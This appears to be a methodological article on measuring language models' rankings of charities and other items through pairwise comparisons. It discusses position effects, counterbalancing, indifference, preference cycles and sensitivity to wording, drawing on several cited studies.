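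When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also matters. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points out of 5. A researcher who asks for a charity's transparency, leadership and cost-effectiveness in one prompt should therefore vary their order.

### Why a ranking can survive many flips

Denney and DiGiuseppe built one scale from JEV's answers in the original order and another from its answers in the reversed order. The two scales correlated at 0.982, although JEV's answer changed for about 9% of the pairs.

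A simplified example shows how this can happen. Twenty charities differ in strength by equal steps, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. When two charities are within three places of each other, the position effect outweighs the difference in strength, so the model's choice flips when the order is reversed. This happens in 54 of the 190 pairs, or 28%. If the researcher asks in both orders and counts each flip as half a win for each charity, the first charity has 17.5 wins, the second 17, the third 16.5 and so on down to 1.5 for the last, which ranks all twenty correctly. A direct comparison of the first and second charities ends in a tie, but the first finishes ahead because it beats the fifth in both orders and the second doesn't.

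Among the top four charities alone, the model's choice in every pair flips when the order is reversed, so each charity has 1.5 wins and they can't be ranked. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) explains in its appendix that when the position effect is larger than the difference between two options, asking once in each order can't recover the preference. This could be the case for GiveWell's four recommended charities.

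Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, is more pessimistic about long lists. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, the best of n items wins all its comparisons in both orders with probability

(1 − ε)^(2(n − 1))

For 20 charities and an error rate of 5%, the best charity's chance of a perfect record is only 14%, and it keeps falling as the list grows. But the best charity doesn't need a perfect record to come first. The formula also treats errors as equally likely in every pair, whereas JEV's flips were almost all in pairs where its confidence was low. JEV's flip rate was close to the 9.5% that a 5% error rate implies, yet its ranking barely changed. Li also found that, for six commercial models, error rates were similar whether the better text came first or second, so their errors didn't favor either position much.

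A ranking can also be stable because it averages over many texts. Zarei and colleagues' four judges often disagreed about individual pairs of summaries but ranked the four summarizing models similarly. Each model appeared in 600 pairs, based on 200 articles. A charity known only by its name offers no such set of texts to average over. Comparing the Net Fund with the Vitamin Fund is a single question, and repeating it repeats any position effect.

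So a high flip rate does little harm if the order varies and each organization is compared with many others, some of them much stronger or weaker. It does more harm when the list is short, the organizations are similar in strength, or each one appears in only a few comparisons. If the order never varies, even a moderate lean can move an organization several places, as the Well Fund's fall showed.

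### Varying the order

The standard way to correct for order in pairwise comparisons is counterbalancing, which means asking about each pair in both orders. The researcher can then average the log-odds if the model's probabilities are available. Otherwise, a pair whose winner changes with the order can count as half a win for each organization. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses counterbalancing to compare models' research ideas, warns against treating the two answers as independent observations, because that would double the apparent sample size. It also reports which pairs' results depend on the order, since an average would hide them.

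A design with fewer questions asks about each pair only once and arranges the names so that each of 20 charities, for example, comes first in nine or ten of its 19 pairs. The position effect then nearly cancels for each charity. If a coin toss decides the order of each pair instead, a position term of 1.0 typically leaves a charity's average log-odds about 0.23 too high or too low. Alphabetical order would shift the averages of the first and last charities by 1.0. With either the balanced or the random order, the researcher can estimate b together with the strengths, assuming b is the same for every pair. Neither design measures the flip rate, so it is worth also asking about a sample of pairs in both orders.

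Ordered lists need more care. Moving the top name to the bottom 19 times produces 20 lists, and each of 20 charities appears in every position once. But a charity that starts directly above another stays above it in 19 of the 20 lists. Adding the reverse of each list solves this, and Xu and colleagues did so for their score descriptions. Random orders worked about as well in their tests, and a few were enough. Three different orders achieved about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders did, and five achieved 87%, while repeating a single order ten times achieved 8%.

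Bito and colleagues raised the agreement between rankings of films and books to 0.72–0.80 by averaging the rankings from three shuffled lists. They reached 0.76–0.83 by having the model pick only the best item, removing it, shuffling the rest and asking again, which takes 25 rounds for a list of 25. Telling the model to ignore the order needs no extra rounds, but the position effect stayed practically the same when Xu and colleagues tried it.

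### Discarding the pairs that flip

Keeping only the pairs on which both answers agree makes the model's preferences look stronger than they are, because the discarded pairs are mostly the close ones. In the earlier example, the Net Fund led by 0.4 in log-odds, which corresponds to winning 60% of the time. To be kept, a result must have the same winner in both orders, so the odds for the two orders multiply and the log-odds add. The position term cancels whatever its size, which doubles the lead to 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, and the Net Fund wins 69% of the consistent results.

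Discarding the pairs that flip also removes the comparisons that separate neighbors. In the example with 20 charities, discarding the 54 pairs that flip leaves the top four winning all their remaining comparisons, none of which are with each other. Zarei and colleagues found that a judge named a consistent winner for all three pairs in a set of three summaries in only 117 to 365 of 800 sets, depending on the judge and the layout. At most 1.7% of the judgments within those sets formed a cycle, but this is less impressive given that the filter had already removed more than half of the sets.

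The order can have a large effect on a result. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes experiments in which mostly older models chose between texts by people and texts by models. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. Dropping those items changed the share of choices for the model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42.4 points in the most extreme case. Counting each item as half a win for each side would have kept these unsettled comparisons in the result.

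## What if the model has no clear preference between two organizations?

A forced choice produces a winner even when the language model has no preference, and given enough of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model can produce a ranking that looks like any other. A ranking is therefore not evidence that the language model had one before the researcher asked. The experiments in this section had models choose between everyday events, moral values, people in need, jokes, baby names and other things, but none tested organizations.

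### Does "always A" mean "no preference"?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt labeled the two events A and B and allowed no other answer. Sometimes a model picked A both before and after the events were swapped, so its choice depended only on the label or the position. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it can't answer "equal". Averaging over the two orders gives each event half a win, which is the right result for an indifferent model.

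Their main evidence is that a Thurstone model fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the others markedly better when they averaged over both orders. In one example, GPT-4o picked whichever option was labeled A when choosing between a car and $3,000. But it consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000, so it did respond to what the options were worth.

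Better predictions from averaging the two orders are compatible with indifference, but they don't establish it. The 20 charities from the previous section differ in strength by equal steps, and the order of the names decides the answer for the 54 pairs that are within three places of each other. If a researcher asks about each pair once, in a random order, about 27 answers will contradict the true strengths, and even a perfect ranking will fail to predict 14% of the answers. If the researcher asks in both orders, the 54 pairs become even splits, and the ranking predicts the other 136 without error. The fit improves even though no two of these charities are equal. The improvement therefore shows that averaging removes something unrelated to the charities, but not whether the remaining preference is zero or just small.

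The car example has the same weakness, because a position effect that outweighs small differences would produce all three results. Amounts closer together would be a better test. A model that is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it still picks option A in both orders at $3,500, $4,000 and $5,000, indifference can't be the reason, because the car would have to be worth the same as each of these sums. The position effect may outweigh a small preference, or the model may have no settled way to compare cars with money.

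The direction of the effect also raises doubts about whether it is a learned code for indifference. When GPT-4o had no consistent winner it leaned toward A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned toward B. If these were learned codes, we might expect each model to keep leaning the same way. But in the experiments on summaries described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.1's lean reversed when the article moved. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always picked the second of two news summaries. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model picked the first of two baby names 82% of the time. A model could have a different code for each task, but an ordinary position effect is a simpler explanation. JEV's choice also sometimes changed with the order, even though it could answer "equal".

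Counting a flipped pair as half a win for each charity is right whether the model is indifferent or a position effect is hiding a small preference. In the first case, the two charities belong at the same rank, but in the second, comparisons with other charities may still separate them.

### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

A more direct way to look for indifference is to offer a neutral option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Gap* with 24 models and 16 abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness. To rank the values by stated preference, they asked the models which of two values should generally take priority. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each possible action served different values, then inferred a second ranking from the chosen actions to see how well the two agreed.

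When the models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to questions about abstract values, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Most of those models would have named a winner in a forced choice. The neutral options also changed how closely a model's ranking from the abstract questions matched its ranking from the dilemmas. When both required a choice, Llama-3.1-405B's two rankings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.2. Adding neutral options only to the abstract questions raised the correlation to about 0.7, and raised it for other models too. When the dilemmas also had neutral options, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

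These results depend on what happened to the neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues left them out of both rankings, because including them would have created many ties. An invented example shows what this can do to two charities that a model compares with 19 others each:

| Charity | Wins | Losses | "Equal" | Win rate without "equal" | Win rate with "equal" as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
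| Net Fund | 15 | 4 | 0 | 79% | 79% |
| Vitamin Fund | 2 | 0 | 17 | 100% | 55% |

The Vitamin Fund overtakes the Net Fund because of two answers. Without the neutral answers, the win rate measures how a charity does only in the comparisons where the model chose one of the two charities, not how it compares with the rest of the list.

The 0.7 therefore measures something narrower than the original 0.2 did. The rise suggests that Llama's clear preferences match its choices in the dilemmas fairly well, and that forced answers about the other pairs had mostly added noise. It doesn't show that Llama has a complete ranking of the 16 values.

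The fall to zero is harder to interpret because few answers remained. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. A model just below that limit would have given a non-neutral answer to about 12 of the 1,200 abstract questions, which is too few to rank 16 values. Two rankings based on so little data would hardly correlate even if the model's values and choices matched perfectly, which means the noise ceiling would be close to zero.

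A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference either. "It depends" is a sensible reply to a general question about privacy and security, even from someone who would nearly always choose privacy. Models also differ in how readily they choose a neutral option. In the dilemmas, Mistral's 8B models gave neutral answers almost every time, while the Llama models mostly chose an action. A study of charities could clarify what a neutral answer means by offering "about equal", "depends on the criterion" and "not enough information" as separate options. It could then present the "about equal" pairs again as forced choices, with the charities in both orders. If the model keeps choosing the same charity, it has a weak preference.

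### Counting cycles

Researchers can check for a lack of clear preference without offering a neutral option by counting cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The three comparisons among A, B and C have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random each time would produce a cycle in 25% of triads (sets of three).

Nobody has to inspect every triad. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one organization beats both others, and an organization with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads. Subtracting these from the total leaves the cycles:

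cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

Suppose the Net Fund beats all five other charities. The Vitamin, Vaccine and Well Funds have three wins each, the School Fund has one, and the Shelter Fund has none. The six charities form 20 triads, and 20 − (10 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0) = 1, so there is one cycle.

Statisticians often report a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number. Six charities can have at most eight cycles, so the one cycle here gives a coefficient of 1 − 1/8, or about 0.88. In long lists, at most about 25% of triads can be cycles, so the coefficient is about 1 minus four times the share of triads that are cycles.

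*Can LLMs Rank?* reports coefficients of 0.79 to 0.93 for three small models that set priorities among homeless people and emergency patients, which corresponds to cycles in roughly 2–5% of triads, far below the 25% expected from coin flips. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. But their list included both receiving $10 and a devastating asteroid impact, and few models would rank such events in the wrong order. Cycles are more common when the options are close, so a low rate for a varied list is weak evidence of how consistently a model would rank GiveWell's four recommended charities.

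Even a model that has a ranking can produce a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If three organizations have Bradley–Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and the model answers once per pair, chance alone produces a cycle 18% of the time. Repeating each question and using the majority answer removes most of these cycles.

A model's choices can be free of cycles even if it has no preference. Blumer and colleagues asked a model to choose between numbers, using 50 versions of the question. One of the most consistent sets of answers came from "which one would you put first?", where only 0.2% of the choices contradicted the single ranking that fit them best. The model had sorted the numbers by size. A model that always chose the charity whose name came first alphabetically would also be perfectly consistent.

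A model that contradicts itself less often does not necessarily produce a more stable ranking. When the small models ranked homeless families, Llama's choices contradicted one another less often than Qwen's (coefficients of consistency of 0.87 and 0.79). But *Can LLMs Rank?* also built two rankings per model from separate random samples of the pairs, and Llama's two rankings agreed less closely than Qwen's (Kendall's tau of 0.88 and 0.93), so Llama's ranking depended more on which pairs were sampled.

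### Several orderings in one model

A model can also produce cycles by switching between orderings that each make sense. Suppose it judges charities by a different criterion in each third of its answers:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per dollar | Net Fund | Vitamin Fund | Well Fund |
| Transparency | Vitamin Fund | Well Fund | Net Fund |
| People reached | Well Fund | Net Fund | Vitamin Fund |

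The Net Fund then beats the Vitamin Fund, the Vitamin Fund beats the Well Fund, and the Well Fund beats the Net Fund, each two thirds of the time. Asking more often only makes the cycle clearer. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one ordering with random noise could explain models' choices. If it could, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Seven open models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule more than chance would explain. This held even when the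 wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

But the test assumes equal noise for every item. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* allows unequal noise, which means a model with only one ordering can still break the rule. If a model's view of A varies widely between answers, A can lose to C fairly often, even though A is better on average than B and B almost never loses to C. Unequal noise can't make the majority choices form a cycle, but Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

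The researchers then described each model's choices as a mixture of up to five orderings. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1 to 4.9. For most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains for half-lives and the self-driving car. Mazeika and colleagues also relied on held-out predictions to conclude that models have one coherent scale of value. But several orderings can predict better even when a single scale predicts well, so good predictions alone don't show that a model has a single ranking.

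Several orderings can't be the whole explanation either. The method found only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, yet this model's choices also broke the rule more often than noise would explain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors related across comparisons could look like extra orderings.

A model can switch between orderings even when the question has a factual answer. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. In two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings, which together account for 41% of its answers, Denver is third, but in the main ordering it is 41st out of 50. Averaging the three orderings would put Denver somewhere in between, where none of them ranks it. A charity that a model knows only from a few conflicting web pages could end up in the middle of a ranking for the same reason.

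### Improving one option step by step

If a model prefers the Vitamin Fund to the Well Fund when the Vitamin Fund saves a life for $4,000, it should still prefer the Vitamin Fund at $3,500. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this kind of consistency on 100 statements from *Utility Engineering*. They gave each statement three less attractive versions and three more attractive ones, then compared the original and its six variants with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. As a statement becomes more attractive, its win rate against any fixed statement should never fall.

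Across 16 model configurations, the win rate never fell as statements were made more attractive in 59.5% of cases on average. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 without chat training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the more attractive one 97.3% of the time.

Indifference doesn't explain the models' inconsistent choices well. An indifferent model would have win rates near 50% after averaging over both orders, but Ajayi and colleagues report that the models chose decisively, with most win rates near 0 or 100%.

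The measure is strict because one different answer out of 20 can make a win rate fall, and most of the curves did rise overall. It is also lenient because a flat line passes, which may have helped the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose curves were notably flat. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41% to 59% and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 25% to 58%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

This experiment also shows that a good fit proves little. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula that used only the version number and the fixed statement to predict whether the model would choose the varied statement. When they compared a held-out answer in which the model chose the varied statement with one in which it didn't, the formula had given the first a higher probability of that choice about 92% of the time. A researcher who looked only at that figure would call the preferences coherent.

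### Rankings of arbitrary names

When a model has nothing else to go on, its choice can depend on the name. Blumer and colleagues had five models choose between common American first names, none of which is clearly better than another. They used 200 pairs, with each pair in both orders, and 50 versions of the question. The models chose a name that starts with a vowel over one that doesn't in 60–76% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 65–75% of comparisons, they chose the name more popular among babies born in 2020, and they tended to reject names popular in 1960. Popularity still mattered when the researchers compared names that were as similar as possible in other ways.

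Such tendencies can add up to an orderly ranking. In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues took the majority answer over the 50 questions and looked for the order that contradicted the fewest choices. That order contradicted 7% of the choices for first names, 9% for invented city names and 17% for numbers. A researcher who knew only the 7% figure might conclude that the model had a well-founded opinion about the names.

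Names probably affect rankings of charities less, because the question is about lives saved per dollar. They should matter most for organizations the model knows little about. A researcher can check by adding a few invented charities to the list, with names that differ in sound and style. If the model ranks these consistently, names may also partly determine how it ranks obscure real charities.

### Tiers instead of exact ranks

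Where a model separates groups of organizations clearly but not the members of each group, tiers describe its answers better than exact ranks do. The earlier example with one cycle would give these tiers:

1. Net Fund
2. Vitamin Fund, Vaccine Fund and Well Fund
3. School Fund
4. Shelter Fund

The tiers contradict none of the model's 15 choices, while any full ranking contradicts at least one. Three full rankings tie for the fewest contradictions. One matches the evaluator's order exactly (Kendall's tau of 1), and the other two have a tau of 0.73. Which of the three a researcher reports could depend on how the software breaks ties. The tiers have a tau-b of 0.89, which is below 1 only because of the ties.

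Experts often use tiers too. The homeless services in *Can LLMs Rank?* sort people into low, medium and high priority, and emergency departments use five levels of urgency. CDP's A List is a single tier. If experts distinguish only between tiers, disagreement about the order within a tier doesn't need explaining.

Tiers don't always have clear boundaries. Among the 20 evenly spaced charities, the model doesn't consistently rank the first above the fourth or the fourth above the seventh, but it does consistently rank the first above the seventh. Any boundary would separate some neighbors that the model treats alike. In that case, it is more accurate to give each charity a range of ranks, such as "between third and ninth", based on how much its rank changes when the researcher repeats the comparisons.

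Tiers also don't help when a model switches between orderings. If it ranks a charity near the top for lives saved per dollar and near the bottom for transparency, putting the charity in a middle tier misrepresents both judgments. The researcher should instead make a separate ranking for each criterion and name that criterion in the question. If the charity still moves between top and bottom under a single criterion, as Denver did for population, the model has no stable rank for it, and leaving it unranked is most accurate.

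## How far does the wording of the question change the ranking?

"Which charity do you prefer?" and "Which charity do you like more?" mean nearly the same thing, so they should produce nearly the same ranking. If the rankings differ by more than random variation, the difference is an artifact of the wording. "Which charity is the largest?" is a different question, and if a model gives the same ranking for "largest" as for "prefer", its ranking probably doesn't depend on the question. Most problems come from wordings between these cases. A researcher may treat "best", "most effective" and "which would you recommend?" as interchangeable when the model answers each one differently.

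### Preferring a film and recommending it

The clearest measurement uses films, not organizations. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral compare 200 films in pairs. Of these films, 80 appeared only on critics' lists, 80 only in box-office rankings, and 40 in both. The models saw only titles and years, in random order, and had to pick one film from each pair. Each model completed five runs of 4,000 comparisons, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each run.

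The standard question was "Which of these two films do you prefer?" The larger of each company's two models also answered three other versions, with 4,000 comparisons for each:

- "Which of these two films do you like more?"
- "Which of these two films is closer to your taste?"
- "You are recommending a film to a general audience. Which would you recommend?"

The rankings for "prefer", "like" and "taste" had an average Spearman correlation of 0.84–0.88 with one another, depending on the model. Their average correlation with the recommendation ranking was only 0.26–0.31.

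Two runs of the "prefer" question correlated at 0.831–0.925 on average across the eight models, so replacing "prefer" with "like" or "taste" changed the ranking little more than a rerun did. Most of the difference between reruns probably came from which pairs of films were compared, because the models nearly always gave the same answer to the same prompt. A run of 4,000 comparisons can cover only about a fifth of the 19,900 possible pairs.

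Random variation can't explain the low correlation with the recommendation ranking. If both rankings have a reliability of 0.88, the true correlation is 0.30–0.35 by the attenuation formula given earlier. Even if the recommendation ranking had a reliability of only 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.39–0.47.

Jee and Shaw set three pass marks before the analysis so they couldn't adjust the standard to fit the results. A model had to give its majority answer at least 95% of the time when it saw the same pair ten times. Its rankings also had to correlate above 0.80 on average across its five runs, and again across the three similar wordings. Every model passed every test it took. The researchers had expected the recommendation question to produce a different ranking and included it as a contrast.

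Cycles made up 3.8–12.7% of triads, depending on the model. Coin flips would have produced 25%, and random choices based on the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths would have produced 16–20%. The models produced fewer cycles than their fitted strengths implied, probably because Bradley–Terry treats a close pair as nearly a coin flip, while these models almost always gave the same answer. The "prefer" rankings are therefore orderly, but a model can have a different orderly ranking for what it recommends, so a low cycle rate for one question is not evidence about the other.

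Critics' favorites did well in the "prefer" rankings, which helps explain the difference. They beat box-office hits in 66–88% of direct comparisons, although the typical hit had about 12 times as many votes on the film site IMDb. *Pather Panchali*, an Indian drama from 1955, and *Yojimbo*, a Japanese film from 1961, were among the top films, while *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie* were near the bottom. Someone who prefers *Pather Panchali* to *Cars 2* could sensibly recommend *Cars 2* to a general audience, so both rankings may be reasonable answers to their own questions.

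Besides changing the verb, the recommendation question gave the model a task and named an audience. "Which charity would you recommend?" names no audience, so its ranking might be closer to the one for "prefer".

### Rewording open questions about brands

Wording can matter more when the model also decides which names to list. In the earlier experiments on brand recommendations, two answers to the same prompt had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.50–0.61. Jack and colleagues also reworded about 20 prompts and ran each version 20 times per model configuration. When the rewording was meant to keep the question the same, as with "best CRM" and "top CRM" (customer relationship management software), the overlap fell to 0.29, about as low as the 0.33 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to identical prompts. When the rewording named a region or language, or narrowed the type of buyer, the overlap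 was only 0.135.

The drop to 0.135 may reflect a real difference in needs, because a startup with fewer than 50 people may need different software from a large company. The drop to 0.29 is more worrying, but some of the supposedly neutral rewordings may also have changed the question. "Recommend a CRM" asks for one product, while "compare top CRMs" asks for several. If one answer recommends two brands and the other recommends six, their overlap can't exceed 2/6, or 0.33, even if the same two brands top both lists. The models also searched the web, so a new wording could lead them to different websites.

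*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reports much more stable brand lists in a similar test. For GPT, the overlap between rewordings was often above 0.6, as high as Jack and colleagues found between identical prompts. The two studies used different prompts, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Translating the question changed the brands much more than rewording it did, perhaps because a search in another language finds different websites and local companies.

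A ranking of 20 named charities should depend less on wording than these lists do, since the model can't add or drop names and doesn't need to search the web.

### Everyday questions about charities

In January 2026, two people spent an hour asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the kind of questions that an ordinary donor might type. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched evidence-based charity recommendations:

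| What the question asked for | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The world's best charities | 4.3 |
| The best charities for helping others | 4.2 |
| The charities with the most impact | 3.5 |
| Ways to help more people | 3.2 |
| Africa's best nonprofits | 2.2 |
| Ways to help animals | 1.3 |

Answers to general questions about the "best" and "most impactful" charities reliably included the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell recommends. When asked about the "best" charities for Africa, all three chatbots listed large nonprofits, and the testers concluded that Gemini and Grok had answered as if "best" meant "largest". A researcher who asks for the "best" charities therefore can't assume that the model will use the same criterion for every list.

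The answers about animals were mostly about pets, wildlife and sponsoring individual animals. When the testers asked why there was so little about farmed animals, all three chatbots gave figures on the scale of the problem. They evidently had the information but hadn't treated it as part of the original question. However, the testers had practically told them what to add by asking about farmed animals.

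The fall from 4.3 to 1.3 doesn't measure the effect of wording. The test covered three chatbots, the scores were subjective, and the questions differed in subject as well as wording. Someone who types "How can i help animals" hasn't asked for organizations, so advice on caring for a pet is a fair answer.

"Best charities in the world" and "most impactful charities" make a better comparison because they ask about the same group. The score fell from 4.3 for "best" to 3.5 for "most impactful", although "impactful" is closer to what evaluators such as GiveWell measure. ChatGPT relied heavily on a single website of doubtful quality for the "most impactful" question. With only three chatbots, one bad search result could explain much of the difference.

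The informal two-prompt test mentioned in the first section concluded that leading models lean toward effective altruism, but its results also depended on wording. In May 2026, its author asked ten configurations of seven models, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" Eight configurations put global health first, and five justified their choices with the principles of effective altruism.

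The other prompt asked for the best jobs "morally speaking" and at first usually produced no concrete advice. The author then added a sentence saying that people disagree and telling the models to pick an answer using their best judgment. With that addition, all ten answers drew on ideas from effective altruism. The extra sentence didn't mention a criterion, but it made the models commit to an answer, as a forced choice does, and their answers then looked like firm opinions.

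One reader asked Gemini a more personal question, in which a parent who has just taken a child to the hospital thinks of families with fewer options and asks how to help. Gemini's answers contained nothing resembling effective altruism. This question points toward sick or injured children, whereas "where would you give it?" leaves the cause open, so the model can answer the two differently without contradicting itself. A conclusion about which charities a model favors may therefore hold only for questions that leave the cause open. The reader tried the prompt only a couple of times, and another reader noticed that answers varied a lot between attempts. The personal story also gives the model information about the asker, which can itself affect the answer.

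### A preference that appears in an estimate

A researcher can also look for a preference without asking for one. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet in which the user and a friend would donate to one charity if the estimate was above a certain threshold, and to another otherwise.

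The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet. A model that ignored the bet should therefore land on each side about half the time. The researchers also swapped the charities, so that a general tendency to guess high or low would cancel out. They calculated

bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates that send the money to the first charity. If 117 of 180 estimates did so, p would be 0.65 and the bias would be 0.30.

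Betley and colleagues tested five pairs of charities on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, with 180 estimates for each pair and model:

| Pair | Bias found |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders – Greenpeace | Claude models favored Doctors Without Borders |
| UNICEF – International Red Cross | Claude models favored UNICEF |
| Against Malaria Foundation – Malaria No More Fund | None |
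| Feeding America – Good360 | None |
| The Nature Conservancy – WWF | None |

With 180 estimates, the margin of error on the bias is about ±0.15, so the test could have missed weak preferences. A model could also have a preference that doesn't affect its estimates. This is less likely for Gemini, whose estimates were strongly biased (about 0.8 on the same scale) when the bet was between a "good cause" and a "bad cause". Such bets generally affected OpenAI's models less, so their lack of bias between charities is weaker evidence that they have no preference.

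This method avoids words such as "best" and "prefer", but it doesn't show which criterion the model used. Claude's bias toward Doctors Without Borders could reflect a view about medical aid and environmental campaigns, about how well the charities are run, or about lives saved per dollar. Likewise, a model that showed no bias toward the Against Malaria Foundation might still rank it above Malaria No More on lives saved per dollar, which the bet didn't test.

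### Why some studies find stable answers and others don't

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording affected the preferences that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini expressed. They reworded the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" They also translated the prompts into six other languages, added typos, replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after long passages of unrelated programming text. The strengths of the models' preferences correlated highly across all these versions. The researchers compared the correlations with those of randomly generated values, which is a weak test because random values correlate at about zero with anything.

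Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options in some prompts, and in others they changed whether the model answered with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the human data.

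In another experiment, the models judged pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Telling the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale.

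These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, partly because the two studies changed different things. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording but always made the model choose between two options. Khan and colleagues mostly changed the answer options or the model's role. A ranking can stay the same across ten wordings of a forced choice and still disappear when the model may answer "no preference".

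The two studies also measure stability differently. If a new prompt raises every charity's score by one point, the average rises by a point but the ranking stays the same. This would register as instability in Khan and colleagues' survey test, but not in the correlations that Mazeika and colleagues report. A large shift in the average answer therefore doesn't prove that a ranking would change.

A third reason is that many of the events Mazeika and colleagues used were so different that no rewording is likely to reverse their order. The correlation between wordings, like reliability, depends on how much the items differ. Suppose each wording shifts every item's score independently, with a variance of 1. The expected correlation between two wordings is then 0.96 if the items' underlying values have a variance of 25, but only 0.50 if those values have a variance of 1. A correlation of 0.96 for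 a varied list therefore doesn't mean that the order of four malaria charities would be stable.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money, animals saved and nuclear war. The models made the same comparisons while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any writing task. Across all 50 outcomes, rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average. But for the outcomes about human lives, the Qwen model's rankings correlated at only 0.80 on average, and at 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most.

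About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The share is this high partly because five contexts make ten pairs, which gives each outcome ten chances to change. For a single pair of contexts, the share was about 22%.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of context with that of ordinary rewording. The models chose between 15 countries on six questions, such as which is more democratic and which has "better vibes". For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the writing task significantly affected the choices in 22 of 60 tests (37%), while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%). At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or more significant results in 30 tests about one time in five, so the paraphrases may have had no effect.

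A Reddit post and a school essay have different readers, so the writing task can change what counts as a good answer, much as the "general audience" did for films. A question without a task isn't a neutral baseline either. With no task, all five models ranked Global North countries higher, relative to Global South countries, than they did on average across the five contexts.

### When the experts answered another question

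Suppose a panel ranks Jee and Shaw's 200 films by how well they suit a general audience, and one model's recommendation ranking matches the panel's perfectly. If a researcher asked this model which films it prefers, the resulting ranking would have a correlation of about 0.3 with the panel's. The researcher could mistake this for a serious disagreement, even though the model and the panel agree completely on which films suit a general audience.

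A ranking that is correct by one criterion can correlate negatively with an expert ranking that uses another. Suppose the six invented charities, from largest to smallest, are the Well, Shelter, Net, School, Vaccine and Vitamin Funds. If a model interprets "best" as "largest" and ranks all six correctly by size, its ranking would have a Spearman correlation of −0.43 with the evaluator's ranking by lives saved per dollar.

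To avoid this, the researcher can take the criterion from the experts' published method and write it into the question:

| Expert ranking | Vague question | Closer to the experts' criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's cost per life saved | Which charity is better? | Which saves more lives per dollar donated, Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A program or the Against Malaria Foundation's mosquito nets? |
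| S&P Global's credit ratings | Which company is more trustworthy? | Which company is more likely to repay its debts in full and on time? |
| Academic reputation in the QS ranking | Which university is better? | Which university do academics around the world regard more highly? |

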